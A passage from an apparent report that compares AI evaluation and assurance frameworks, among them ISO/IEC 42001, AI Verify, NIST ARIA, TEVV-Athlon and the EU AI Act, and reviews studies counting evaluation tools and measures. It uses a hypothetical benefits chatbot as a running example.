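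Companies are certified by outside certification bodies, not by ISO. The certification body's auditors first review the company's documents, then interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. The company has to fix any serious gaps they find before it gets the certificate. Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. A separate 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

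The certificate means that, based on what the auditors sampled, the company's management system meets the standard within a stated scope. It is not evidence that any particular model is accurate, safe or fair. The standard sets no minimum accuracy, and auditors can complete their work without querying a model. They would check that the company has a testing procedure and has kept the records.

Two vendors could both keep their certificates even if one's benefits chatbot was right 95% of the time and the other's 70%, as long as each had assessed the risks, set its own criteria and met them. The agency would learn that each vendor has someone in charge of AI risk and a way of handling problems. That is useful, but the agency would still need to test the chatbots itself.

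The certificate's scope is easy to overlook. A vendor may have certified only one product line or office and still use the certification logo in all its marketing. An agency that wants to rely on the certificate should ask whether the scope covers the chatbot, and read the statement of applicability to see which controls the vendor left out.

Despite these limits, certification includes an outside review, which the NIST framework lacks. An outsider examines the evidence and returns a year later, though the company pays that outsider, as companies pay their financial auditors.

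### Questions that teams answer about themselves

In 2020, an expert group set up by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a questionnaire that turns the group's earlier ethics guidelines into questions under seven requirements. Verma and colleagues list these as human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. Many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether people can safely stop the system.

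The expert group recommended that the list be filled in by a team including lawyers, managers, developers and the front-line staff who will work with the system. The questions deal mainly with design, data, testing and oversight during use, and less with whether anyone needs the system.

A web version of ALTAI produces recommendations and a chart of how well the system does on each requirement. The chart is the closest thing to a grade in any of these frameworks, but it deserves little trust as one because the team supplies the answers and doesn't have to show anyone evidence. A careful team that admits its doubts could easily score below a careless one. The list is much more useful for finding out what a team has forgotten.

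Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist is narrower. Madaio, Stark and colleagues developed it with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies, as described in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020). It covers six stages of a product's life: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. In the envision stage, the team imagines the system in use, looks for ways it could treat some groups worse than others, and seeks the views of people it may affect. If the team can't remove a potential harm, it should document why or consider stopping. Similar tasks recur in later stages so that a team that changes the product has to reconsider fairness.

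The checklist has no score, and its designers wanted teams to adapt it and use it to start conversations, partly because they worried about box-ticking. It gives fairly direct instructions and ties them to particular points in development, such as the meeting where managers approve a product. But it deals only with fairness, so the benefits vendor could have followed it faithfully and still built a chatbot that was of little use. If a caseworker had mentioned in one of those conversations that she already knew the rules, it would have been by luck.

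### Model cards and datasheets

Documentation templates are for people outside the team. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed one for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The developer describes the model's intended uses, the uses to avoid, the data behind the model, the test results and any ethical concerns. The most valuable part is a breakdown of results by group and by condition. A card for the benefits chatbot could have shown 60% accuracy on questions about students next to the 90% overall, if the vendor had thought to report results for students separately.

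*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) contains a similar template for data, inspired by the sheets that accompany electronic components. Its questions cover why a dataset was created, how it was collected and cleaned, and how it is used, distributed and maintained. One question is "Is there a label or target associated with each instance?"

Someone who knows the dataset can quickly say whether every item has a label, and anyone with a copy can check the answer. Reasonable people could argue at length about whether an organisation's goals for AI are "understood". But the answer about labels reveals far less, because a fully labelled dataset may still be the wrong one. Broad items such as NIST's at least leave room for someone to raise that possibility.

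Datasheets can document test data as well as training data. If the benefits vendor had written one for its 500 questions, it would have had to state who created them, and the agency could have learned that the vendor's own engineers wrote them. Model cards mostly cover modelling and validation, datasheets cover data collection and processing, and neither covers much of deployment. The developer writes both documents, which contain no verdict, and readers can often do little to verify them.

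Developers have interpreted the templates loosely, which makes their documents hard to compare. NIST is now working on a common version. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes draft guidance and templates for public-facing documentation. Comments closed in September, and NIST plans to revise the draft further before handing it to a standards organisation. NIST's templates cover both datasets and models, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. A shared format would make gaps easier to spot, but it wouldn't make the contents more accurate.

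### An internal audit from start to finish

Documents are more useful when someone has the job of reading them and following them up. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an early, complete procedure for this, called SMACTR after the initials of its stages. The auditors work for the company but not for the product team, and do most of their work before launch. The procedure draws on practices in aerospace, medical devices and finance.

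1. Scoping. The auditors read the product's requirements and the company's ethical principles. They set out what the system is for and whom it could harm, in an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping. They work out who is involved in the system and interview the people who built it. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique in which one lists the ways a thing can fail and ranks them by how likely and how serious they are.
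3. Artifact collection. Using a checklist, they gather the team's documents, including model cards and datasheets. If a document doesn't exist, they have learned something about how the team worked.
4. Testing. They run the system, sometimes with adversarial tests, and concentrate on the risks that ranked highest. They then chart the likelihood and severity of what they find.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the expectations from the scoping stage, and work with the product team on a plan for reducing the risks. They also write a summary report and keep a file on the history of the design.

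The company can then decide whether to launch. This framework is clearer than the others described so far about the order of work and which documents the auditors write and which they collect.

Testing comes fourth in the procedure. In the benefits case, the auditors would therefore have asked who was going to use the chatbot, and for what, before choosing questions for it. The answers would have given them a reason to include more questions about students or to advise the agency against the project. The procedure also combines process checks with output tests.

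Raji and colleagues illustrated their internal audit framework with invented cases, one of them a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile, so their paper doesn't show how a real company would respond to unwelcome findings. An audit that ends around launch also can't establish what happens once the system is in use. And the company being audited pays the auditors. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as independent, and that companies rarely share the results.

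### Choosing a framework

An organisation may struggle to work out which of the many available frameworks are meant for it. Narayanan and Schoeberl reviewed about 40 that were free to use and sorted them by who would carry them out and how they are organised. A framework may be meant for a development and production team, which includes engineers, data scientists and user researchers, or for a governance team, which includes executives and others who oversee the work. It may be organised around a system's components (such as its data or model), the stages of its lifecycle, or its characteristics (such as fairness or security). A framework can belong to more than one of these groups.

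The table gives their classification, along with who checks the work and what comes out.

| Framework | Team | Focus | Who checks | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Governance | Lifecycle | Nobody | No formal result |
| GAO framework | Governance | All three | An auditor | Findings |
| Raji and colleagues' procedure | Governance | Lifecycle | Internal auditors | A report and a plan |
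| Microsoft's checklist | Governance | Components, lifecycle | The team itself | Notes and decisions |
| Datasheets | Development | Components, lifecycle | Readers, where they can | A document |
| Model cards | Development | Components | Readers, where they can | A document |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not classified | Not classified | A certification body | A certificate |
| ALTAI | Not classified | Not classified | The team itself | A self-scored chart |

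The benefits agency has managers but no engineers, so it would choose from the governance frameworks. To follow the chatbot from purchase to retirement, it would need one that covers the lifecycle. The vendor's engineers would start with model cards and datasheets.

Some combinations have no frameworks. Narayanan and Schoeberl found none for development teams that focuses on the lifecycle alone, and they suggest that an organisation in that position combine existing frameworks, search for newer ones or write its own. The gap is smaller than it looks, because they placed a framework under development only if all its tasks were development tasks, and most of those they placed under governance also include work for engineers.

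The matrix is a sensible way to narrow 40 candidates to five. It is little help in choosing among those five, because it classifies frameworks by user and subject and doesn't assess how well they work. It dates from June 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, so it omits that standard. It also omits ALTAI, although it lists the ethics guidelines behind ALTAI under governance and characteristics.

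### Process duties under the EU AI Act

All these frameworks are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. The EU's AI Act makes similar practices compulsory for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the Act, in fields such as hiring, education, policing and essential public services, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as machinery. The list covers tools that assess whether people qualify for public benefits, but it might not cover a chatbot that only explains the rules to caseworkers, depending on the chatbot's intended purpose. General-purpose models have separate rules.

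Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name:

- Risk management. The provider must identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it has defined beforehand.
- Data governance. Data for training, validation and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The provider has to look for possible biases and record where the data came from.
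- Documentation. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must draw up technical documentation that lets authorities judge whether it complies. The system must also keep logs automatically.
- Quality management. The provider needs written policies and procedures for design, testing, data and dealing with regulators, and must set out which managers and staff are responsible for what.
- Post-market monitoring. The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, and report serious incidents.

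The duties on testing and data are close to what the benefits agency needed. For example, a provider that considers the setting in which the system will be used should notice the students. The Act also sets requirements for outputs, including an appropriate level of accuracy, but gives no figure. The duties run from design to monitoring, but none requires the provider to show that the system is worth building.

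For most of the high-risk purposes listed in the Act, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Notified bodies, which are independent assessors designated by EU member states, assess only some biometric systems and products that already need an outside assessment under other EU laws. Verma and colleagues overstate this role when they describe notified bodies as responsible for evaluating high-risk systems in general before deployment. Regulators can demand the documentation afterwards, and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for small companies.

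None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. The Act states its duties in general terms, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for turning them into detailed requirements. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has formally recognised, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding duty. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October they released a draft standard on quality management for comment, the first of the set to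 reach that stage, and adopted special measures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not fill the gap. That standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses the danger that a particular product poses to other people, so European standards bodies are writing their own quality management standard. Without recognised standards, a provider must decide from the wording of the law alone what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and when data are "sufficiently representative".

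## Frameworks that combine tests, process checks and evidence from use

The EU's AI Act sets out what a provider must achieve but, until the standards are published, gives very little detail on what would prove it. Singapore's voluntary AI Verify framework lists steps to take and evidence to keep for every aim, and a few of its items require tests on the system itself. Other frameworks also cover the people who use a system and what happens to them.

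### AI Verify, item by item

Singapore's Info-communications Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation published the current *AI Verify Testing Framework* in 2025. It has 11 principles: transparency; explainability; reproducibility; safety; security; robustness; fairness; data governance; accountability; human agency and oversight; and inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being.

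In AI Verify, each principle has one or more "outcomes", meaning what the organisation wants to achieve. Each outcome has one or more processes for achieving it, and each process has a description of the evidence that would confirm it. The team answers "Yes", "No" or "N/A" for each process and elaborates if it thinks this is necessary.

The AI Verify framework is for developers, internal compliance teams and external auditors. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* web page, it began in May 2022 as a trial version for traditional AI, such as models that sort or score people. The authorities had consulted companies including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines. A 2025 revision added generative AI.

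The evidence can vary a lot between items. Item 1.1.5 calls for the team to consult end users at the earliest stages of development, "to communicate how the technology is used and how it will be deployed". The evidence for this item is a record of that communication, such as a letter or an email.

Item 2.1.1 applies only to traditional AI, so a bank's loan model is a better example than the benefits chatbot. The team uses a technical tool to calculate feature contributions, meaning how much each piece of information about an applicant, such as income or length of employment, raises or lowers the model's score. The tool's output is the evidence. An auditor with the same model and data could rerun the tool and compare the results, which isn't possible with a consultation. The item sets no limit on how much any one feature may contribute, so the bank still has to decide whether the contributions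 are acceptable.

Most of the framework resembles item 1.1.5. The full document has 112 items:

| Evidence required | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results from a technical tool | 5 | 4% |
| Internal records of technical work or testing | 22 | 20% |
| Other documents, such as policies, letters and logs | 85 | 76% |

The documentary items therefore outnumber the technical ones by 107 to 5. For 22 of the documentary items, the team must do technical work, such as giving a model the same input several times to see whether the answers agree, but the evidence is the team's own record of that work. Item 3.12.1, one of these 22, would be valuable to the benefits agency. Under it, an organisation that uses someone else's model should assemble its own test set and check the vendor's accuracy claim.

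The five technical items cover feature contributions, robustness, harmful output from generative AI, and fairness in traditional and generative systems. Of the 104 items that apply to a chatbot, only three are technical. These counts are a poor measure of effort, because writing a policy might take an afternoon, while the safety item alone includes benchmark tests and adversarial testing at several points in the system's life. The total also depends on the version. The AI Verify Foundation's web page shows 106 checks under the same 11 principles.

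### What a "Yes" proves

The benefits vendor could satisfy item 1.1.5 by answering "Yes" and attaching an email that it sent to 40 caseworkers in the project's first month, describing the chatbot and how their offices would use it. An auditor who reads the email knows that the vendor contacted users early, which is more than she would learn from the "Yes" alone.

She doesn't know whether any of the 40 replied. Even if they had all said they needed a different tool and the vendor had built the same chatbot anyway, the "Yes" would still be correct, because the item describes a consultation whose purpose is to tell users about the technology.

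Three other items come closer to the problem, and a vendor that followed them all conscientiously would probably have found out that it was building the wrong tool. Item 9.1.1 calls for evidence that the organisation tried to understand users' needs, and item 9.10.1 for evidence that it used the feedback it received. Under item 9.11.1, the organisation compares the AI system with alternatives that don't use AI.

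But these items also accept documents, so someone has to read and judge the documents. An external auditor using AI Verify could ask users what happened to their views, as GAO's auditors do, but would have to do so on her own initiative.

AI Verify gives more instructions than NIST's framework on what to do with some results. The team should identify who decides whether the safety test scores are acceptable, such as the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team. Suggested evidence of monitoring after launch includes alerting administrators, pausing the system if it crosses a threshold, and reviewing decisions it made while performing badly. The organisation sets the thresholds. Answering "No" to an item has no set consequence.

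### A testing framework for British departments

The UK's framework for any public body that builds or buys AI comes from software testers. Boban (2025) wrote *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* for the Cross-Government Testing Community, and testers from the Home Office, NHS England and other public bodies reviewed it.

It also has 11 principles, but they are advice on testing. Five concern what to test: the data, the system's behaviour when nobody is watching it, its performance under load, any unintended behaviour, and whether it fails safely. Four concern how to test: in realistic conditions, from the start of the project, again after every change, and with more effort where the risks are greater. The last two are to check that people can understand the system's decisions, and to treat ethical problems as risks to test for.

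Boban divides a project into seven stages and gives examples of what a team should have to show for each:

| Stage | Example of what the team produces |
|---|---|
| Planning and design | Target values for accuracy, errors and response time |
| Data collection and preparation | A check that the data cover every major type of enquiry in last year's records |
| Model development and training | Error rates for different groups on data kept out of training |
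| Validation and verification | A recommendation to deploy, deploy with conditions, or rework |
| Operational readiness | A way for staff to override the system or shut it down |
| Deployment | A record of who approved the launch |
| Monitoring | Incident reports and scheduled retests |

Nine testing modules cover data and inputs; basic functions; bias and fairness; explainability and transparency; robustness and attacks; speed and efficiency; integration with other systems; user acceptance and ethical review; and monitoring. Teams choose among them according to the system's risk and type. For a simple rule that grants a benefit to people with income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000, testers would try someone who meets both conditions, someone who meets one, someone who meets neither, and someone who earns exactly £20,000. For a generative system, people also have to judge whether the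 answers are correct, relevant and suitable in tone.

This would have helped the benefits agency a good deal. Checking the test questions against last year's enquiries should have revealed the shortage of questions about students. Setting targets during planning would have given the agency a pass mark in advance. Caseworkers would have tried the chatbot before launch, in the user acceptance tests. Boban's sample results include the share of users who complete a task without errors with the AI's help.

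But user acceptance testing comes after the agency has paid for the chatbot. The sample outputs for the planning stage are a list of risks, an impact assessment, performance targets and a list of legal requirements, none of which records whether caseworkers want the chatbot.

Some of the suggested measures are also hard to interpret, such as how often staff override the AI's decisions, which Boban recommends tracking. Boban observes that a high rate may mean that staff distrust the system or that the model is poor. A low rate is more ambiguous, because it could mean either that the AI's advice is good or that staff are accepting bad advice. Wrong suggestions did mislead caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' experiment. Boban does raise the related danger that staff who rely on an AI system may lose the skills they need to check it.

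Departments may adapt the framework as they like, and Boban describes it as neither a checklist nor a rigid standard. But it connects results to decisions more closely than most process frameworks do. The testers make a recommendation, and a named senior official or board decides whether to go ahead.

### ARIA puts people in front of the system

Under AI Verify and the UK framework, organisations mostly examine their own systems. In NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, developers submit applications and NIST runs the tests. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, and NIST (2025) published a report on it.

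NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used scripted prompts to check what an application could do. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary task and then filled in a questionnaire. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST said that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance. Weidinger and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar progression, from a model's capabilities to people's interaction with it, then to its effects on society.

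The pilot had three tasks, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. An application that discussed television series without giving away the plot represented systems that hold private or dangerous information. A meal planner that had to respect dietary restrictions represented the risks of personalised advice, including bias. A travel planner represented systems that state falsehoods with confidence. The stand-ins let NIST run attacks without endangering anyone, but an application that keeps plot details secret may not be equally good at protecting personal data, such as a benefit claimant's address.

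Annotators marked 508 conversations, and NIST combined their marks with the testers' questionnaires into a Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx, which runs from 0 to 10. Higher scores mean more risk. The calculation is a "measurement tree", a structure that *Branching Out* (2025) defines formally. Scores for single questions feed into one score for the annotators and another for the users, which feed into a score for each level of testing and then into one overall score. These are NIST's examples for validity and reliability:

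| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application doing a different task. Comparing scores within a column is more informative. In all three columns, the overall score equals the worst of the three level scores, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad result at another.

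Testing the TV guide only with scripted prompts would have produced a score of 2.29, but its score in field testing was nearly double that. The meal planner, by contrast, did worst on the scripted prompts. NIST lists only eight of these for the meal planner, including a request for a Fourth of July barbecue suitable for someone with coeliac disease, so that score may reflect the choice of prompts as much as the application.

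Users and annotators also disagreed. In field testing, users' answers gave the meal planner a risk score of 2.03, against 3.56 from the annotators, and gave the TV guide 5.00, against 3.58. This is a good reason to collect both, because the annotators weren't infallible. In 111 of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they said they couldn't tell.

Field testing still differs from real use. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* describes the set-up as one that "simulates deployment contexts". NIST told testers to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal and afterwards asked how likely they were to cook it, but nobody checked whether they did or whether it made them ill. NIST accessed the applications through a programming interface, so it could see how they behaved but not how developers had chosen the data or whether they had spoken to any users. ARIA might therefore have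 shown that the benefits chatbot gave students bad advice, but not that the vendor's engineers wrote the test questions.

NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight, reporting or certification. Participants benefit by learning how their applications behave. The overview scheduled a first full evaluation for spring 2025. NIST published the pilot report in November 2025 and a manual on the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation in September 2026.

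### TEVV-Athlon leaves the choice of tests to the organisation

Organisations that use NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework choose their own tasks and questions, whereas NIST chose those for ARIA. NIST released the framework as a draft on 7 August 2026 and opened it for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a method for constructing an assessment, which is itself called a TEVV-Athlon. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The draft includes a worked example and practical guidance.

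Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, sets out the four stages:

1. Articulate and organise. The organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them.
2. Define and construct. It decides what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure. It runs the tests.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It works out what the results mean for its decisions.

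If the benefits agency stated its objective as "families get a decision sooner, with no more errors", it would need to measure how long each application takes and how many errors it contains, as well as the chatbot's accuracy on the questions each office receives. It might watch ten caseworkers handle invented cases, then look at the usage logs after a month. Someone would then have to judge whether the evidence justified installing the chatbot in more offices.

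If the objective were "answer questions about eligibility accurately", the same four stages could lead back to the vendor's 500 questions and its score of 92%. The method can't correct a poor objective, but it does require the organisation to write its objective down, so a caseworker or manager can object to it.

Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, likes this flexibility but worries that organisations will turn the framework into another checklist. The draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one when people make it their target. Marks suggests that anyone relying on an evaluation ask what the evaluators were trying to learn, why they chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what they didn't test. A county agency with no engineers could ask a vendor these questions. In the invented case, an honest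 answer to the last question would have been that the evaluators didn't test caseworkers.

Because of this flexibility, two vendors could each build a sound TEVV-Athlon around different objectives, and the agency would have no common score for comparing them. To get one, it would have to set the objectives itself and require both vendors to use them.

### Four levels, from the model to people's lives

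One framework from international development extends to results in use. It comes from the research network J-PAL, the Center for Global Development and the Agency Fund, which first developed it. In *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, Abrol, Chia and colleagues divide evaluation into four levels, each with a broader question than the last.

**Level 1** tests whether the AI model behaves as its developers want. Evaluators write ideal answers to typical questions and score the AI's answers against them. In one example, a woman tells a pregnancy helpline that she has had a headache and vomiting since the previous morning and can't see properly. The AI connects her to a nurse and scores 5 out of 5 for relevance, 4 for empathy and 5 for completeness, or 93% overall. Weighting the three equally is questionable, because an answer that missed the emergency could still earn up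 to a third of the marks for empathy. Abrol and colleagues partly address this by telling funders to look separately at measures such as the rate of unsafe responses.

**Level 2** evaluates whether people use the product as intended. The evidence is mostly usage data, which software can record easily. Developers can also give different users different versions, such as a chatty farming adviser and a concise one, and see which group keeps coming back.

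At **level 3, the user**, evaluators examine whether the AI system changes what people think, feel or do. An AI tutor that students use every day may still leave them less able to work on their own. Evaluators would look at whether students set goals, check their own progress and feel more confident. They might compare the AI tutor with a simpler program that assigns the same kind of exercises.

**Level 4, development outcomes: does the product improve health, income or learning at a reasonable cost?** Evaluators need to estimate what would have happened without the product, ideally through a randomised trial. Abrol and colleagues cite a trial of Letrus, a platform that gives feedback on students' essays, in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Students who used it wrote more essays, had more individual contact with their teachers and scored higher on national writing tests than those who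 didn't. Teachers could leave repetitive marking to the software. The state then extended Letrus to all its schools.

Abrol and colleagues want funders to match their demands to the product's stage and, in particular, not to require an impact trial of a product that doesn't yet work. Leaving the trial until later saves money. In the hypothetical benefits case, a level 2 check of the logs would have shown within weeks that caseworkers had stopped opening the chatbot.

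Passing a level is weaker evidence than failing it. If nobody uses a chatbot, it almost certainly isn't helping anyone, but heavy use doesn't show that it helps. That is why Abrol and colleagues keep the last two levels. Level 2 includes whether the product solves a meaningful problem for its users, but evaluators can answer that only once there is a product.

### Examining decisions or extending the tests

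AI Verify, the UK framework and the assurance framework of Kim and colleagues all examine design decisions directly. With the first two, an assessor can look at why the team chose a model, where the data came from and who approved the launch. AI Verify also covers whether the team considered not using AI.

ARIA and the four-level framework test people's behaviour as well as a model's answers, and level 4 of the latter covers effects on people's lives. Both can show that a decision was bad without examining how anyone made it. Singapore has also extended testing beyond model answers, with a pilot in which outside specialists tested companies' generative AI applications. TEVV-Athlon could include evidence about the effects of decisions or about how they were made, but NIST presents it as a way to assess a system's real-world impact, so most of its users will probably concentrate on what the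 system does.

Checks on design decisions can stop a bad project before anyone has spent much, but they rely heavily on documents that the team wrote about itself. Usage logs and trials are harder to explain away, but they come late. The benefits agency would do well to use both kinds of evidence. It could compare the proposed system with non-AI alternatives before signing a contract, as in AI Verify, set targets before testing, as in the UK framework, and review the logs in the first month.

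The table compares ten frameworks by what they examine, their scope, the evidence they accept and the actions they call for. The row for NIST's risk management framework describes the 2023 version because its successor is still a draft.

| Framework | Examines | Lifecycle stages | Evidence | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Outputs | Testing, validation | Benchmark runs | Document the intended use of results; the evaluator decides the rest |
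| NIST risk management framework | Process, outputs, a little on results in use | Nearly all; thin on data processing and modelling | Whatever the organisation chooses | Suggestions, including setting limits, but no actual limits |
| GAO framework | Process, some outputs | Value proposition to monitoring | Documents, interviews, performance data | Auditors report findings |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | All, through the management system | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Fix serious gaps to get the certificate |
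| Raji and colleagues' procedure | Process, outputs | Value proposition to the launch decision | Documents, interviews, test runs | Agree a plan to reduce risks, then decide on launch |
| AI Verify | Mostly process, some outputs | All nine | Documents for 107 items, tool results for 5 | Named roles judge some scores; nothing set for a "No" |
| UK cross-government framework | Outputs, process, some evidence from use | All nine; thin on value proposition | Test results, user feedback, approvals | Deploy, deploy with conditions, or rework |
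| ARIA | Outputs, users' reactions | Validation, in simulated use | Scripted prompts, attacks, user sessions, questionnaires | Developers learn from it; no pass or fail |
| TEVV-Athlon (draft) | Whatever the objectives require | Depends on the objectives | Data from tests the organisation designs | Interpret the results for the organisation's decisions |
| Four-level framework | Outputs, use, results in use | Validation to monitoring | Scored answers, usage data, surveys, randomised trials | Improve and retest; run an impact trial only when the product works |

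## What systematic counts of frameworks and tools show

Ten well-known frameworks can't show what hundreds of others are like. Since 2022, several research groups have collected large numbers of evaluation tools, measures or rules and sorted them by what they cover. Their results appear to conflict. In one collection, standards and checklists easily outnumber tools for testing performance, while in others most entries concern models and their outputs.

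### Tools by lifecycle stage

Kuehnert and colleagues classified 226 tools by their nine lifecycle stages, which this report has used so far. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus with combinations of terms such as "AI governance" and "responsible AI auditing", took the top 100 results for each, and went through the tools in five earlier reviews. After removing duplicates, they had 1,313 papers, but only 416 were on the subject. Some of the rest matched the search terms but were about using AI to audit companies' accounts.

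The final 226 tools had to be in English, publicly available and concrete, such as code, a questionnaire or a detailed guide, and it had to be clear who should use them or which stage they were for. Two of the researchers independently labelled a small subset and agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for stages and 0.82 for roles (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They then labelled the rest individually.

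The percentages they report are for the 82 tools that came with some evidence of validation:

| Stage | Validated tools that address it | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | 14 | 17.1% |
| Problem formulation | 27 | 32.9% |
| Data collection | 41 | 50.0% |
| Data processing | 44 | 53.7% |
| Statistical modelling | 49 | 59.8% |
| Testing | 39 | 47.6% |
| Validation | 42 | 51.2% |
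| Deployment | 19 | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 22 | 26.8% |

Most tools address several lifecycle stages, between three and four on average, but these tend to be neighbouring stages in the middle. Only three of the 82 tools address both value proposition and monitoring. Two of those three, GAO's framework and Microsoft's fairness checklist, address all nine stages. The current AI Verify framework and the UK government's testing framework also address all nine, but both date from 2025, the year the review came out.

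The benefits vendor went wrong at the stage with the fewest tools. Kuehnert and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to researchers' interest in technical tasks, such as measuring fairness or explaining a model's predictions. They also think people tend to see ethical problems as something to deal with later.

The tools are mostly for technical staff. Of the 82 tools, 78.0% address the work of developers and 53.7% that of designers, a group that includes product managers and compliance experts. Only 18.3% address an organisation's leaders, 11.0% end users and 9.8% affected communities. Most of the few tools for affected communities deal with monitoring. One is a browser extension that tells people, after they have been targeted with political advertising, who might have targeted them.

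No validated tool is for end users at the value proposition stage. One, Microsoft's Community Jury, is for affected communities at that stage, and it brings members of the public into decisions about a system. Tools for other groups may still involve consulting end users. GAO's framework, for example, counts as a tool for auditors, but auditors who use it are supposed to interview end users.

A more serious problem is that the labels don't show how thoroughly a tool covers each stage. Microsoft's checklist counts towards all nine stages, although it covers only fairness. The European questionnaire ALTAI is listed as an example for value proposition, although it has little on that stage. PyRIT, an adversarial testing tool, is listed as an example for deployment. A single question about whether anyone needs the system could count as much as a full procedure for finding out, so 17.1% probably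 overstates the help available at the start of a project.

### What passes for validation

Kuehnert and colleagues looked for any sign that a tool's creators had checked its usability or effectiveness, and found one for 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%). They give the number without such evidence as "151 of 226, 63.7%". The 151 is probably a mistake, because 82 and 151 add up to 233, and 63.7% of 226 is 144.

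Even 36.3% is generous, because it includes tools validated only by hypothetical case studies, as well as those validated by experiments, tests of code, pilots and reports from real use. A hypothetical case can show how a tool is meant to work, but the tool's inventor decides the outcome. By this standard, the imaginary photo booth that Raji and colleagues used to illustrate their internal audit procedure would count as validation, as would the two hypothetical cases for model cards. GAO's framework also qualifies, although GAO never tested its effects.

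Kuehnert and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that many of the validations are far removed from the settings where people would use the tools. Their figure is too low in another respect, because they relied on each tool's own documentation and so missed later studies by other researchers. They argue that organisations under time pressure are unlikely to look for those studies, which seems fair.

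They recommend that toolmakers treat a tool rather like an AI system, first testing whether it changes what an organisation does, then checking whether it works for other kinds of AI system, and continuing to check it as development practices change. They concede that toolmakers have little money for validation and that focusing on it too narrowly could stifle new ideas. But without validation, an organisation may feel reassured by a tool that does nothing.

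### Measures of models, outputs and people

Counting tools and counting measures can give different results, because one tool may contain dozens of measures and another none. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) counted measures, meaning ways of quantifying a property of a system. They searched two computing databases for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023, followed up citations and asked experts for more. They found 791 measures in 257 papers.

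All of these are supposed to show whether a system lives up to one of 11 ethical principles, so a plain accuracy score doesn't count unless a paper presents it as evidence of, say, fairness. Rismani and colleagues sorted the measures by the part of the system they describe:

| Part of the system | Measures | Share of the 791 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 453 | 57.3% | Stereotyped associations between words inside the model |
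| Output | 337 | 42.6% | The ratio between two groups' rates of loan approval |
| Users' interaction with the output | 201 | 25.4% | How often people follow the system's suggestions |
| Data or input | 128 | 16.2% | How prominently different groups appear in training images |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a measure can describe more than one part. Very few measures describe a full system, and most of those concern its energy use or emissions.

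What the measures cover varies a good deal by principle. Fairness accounts for 367 of the 791 measures, and seven in eight of those describe the model or its output. Trust accounts for 84, of which 81 concern users' interaction with the system, for example by asking people how far they trust it. Such answers are hard to interpret on their own because users may not know how accurate the system is. In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, caseworkers had almost no idea how accurate the suggestions they saw were.

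Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) came with an explicit criterion for judging whether a result is good or bad, and few of the papers behind those measures discussed where to set the threshold. Most of the criteria are about fairness and call for parity between groups, which real systems rarely achieve. Practitioners therefore use rules of thumb, such as requiring a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's.

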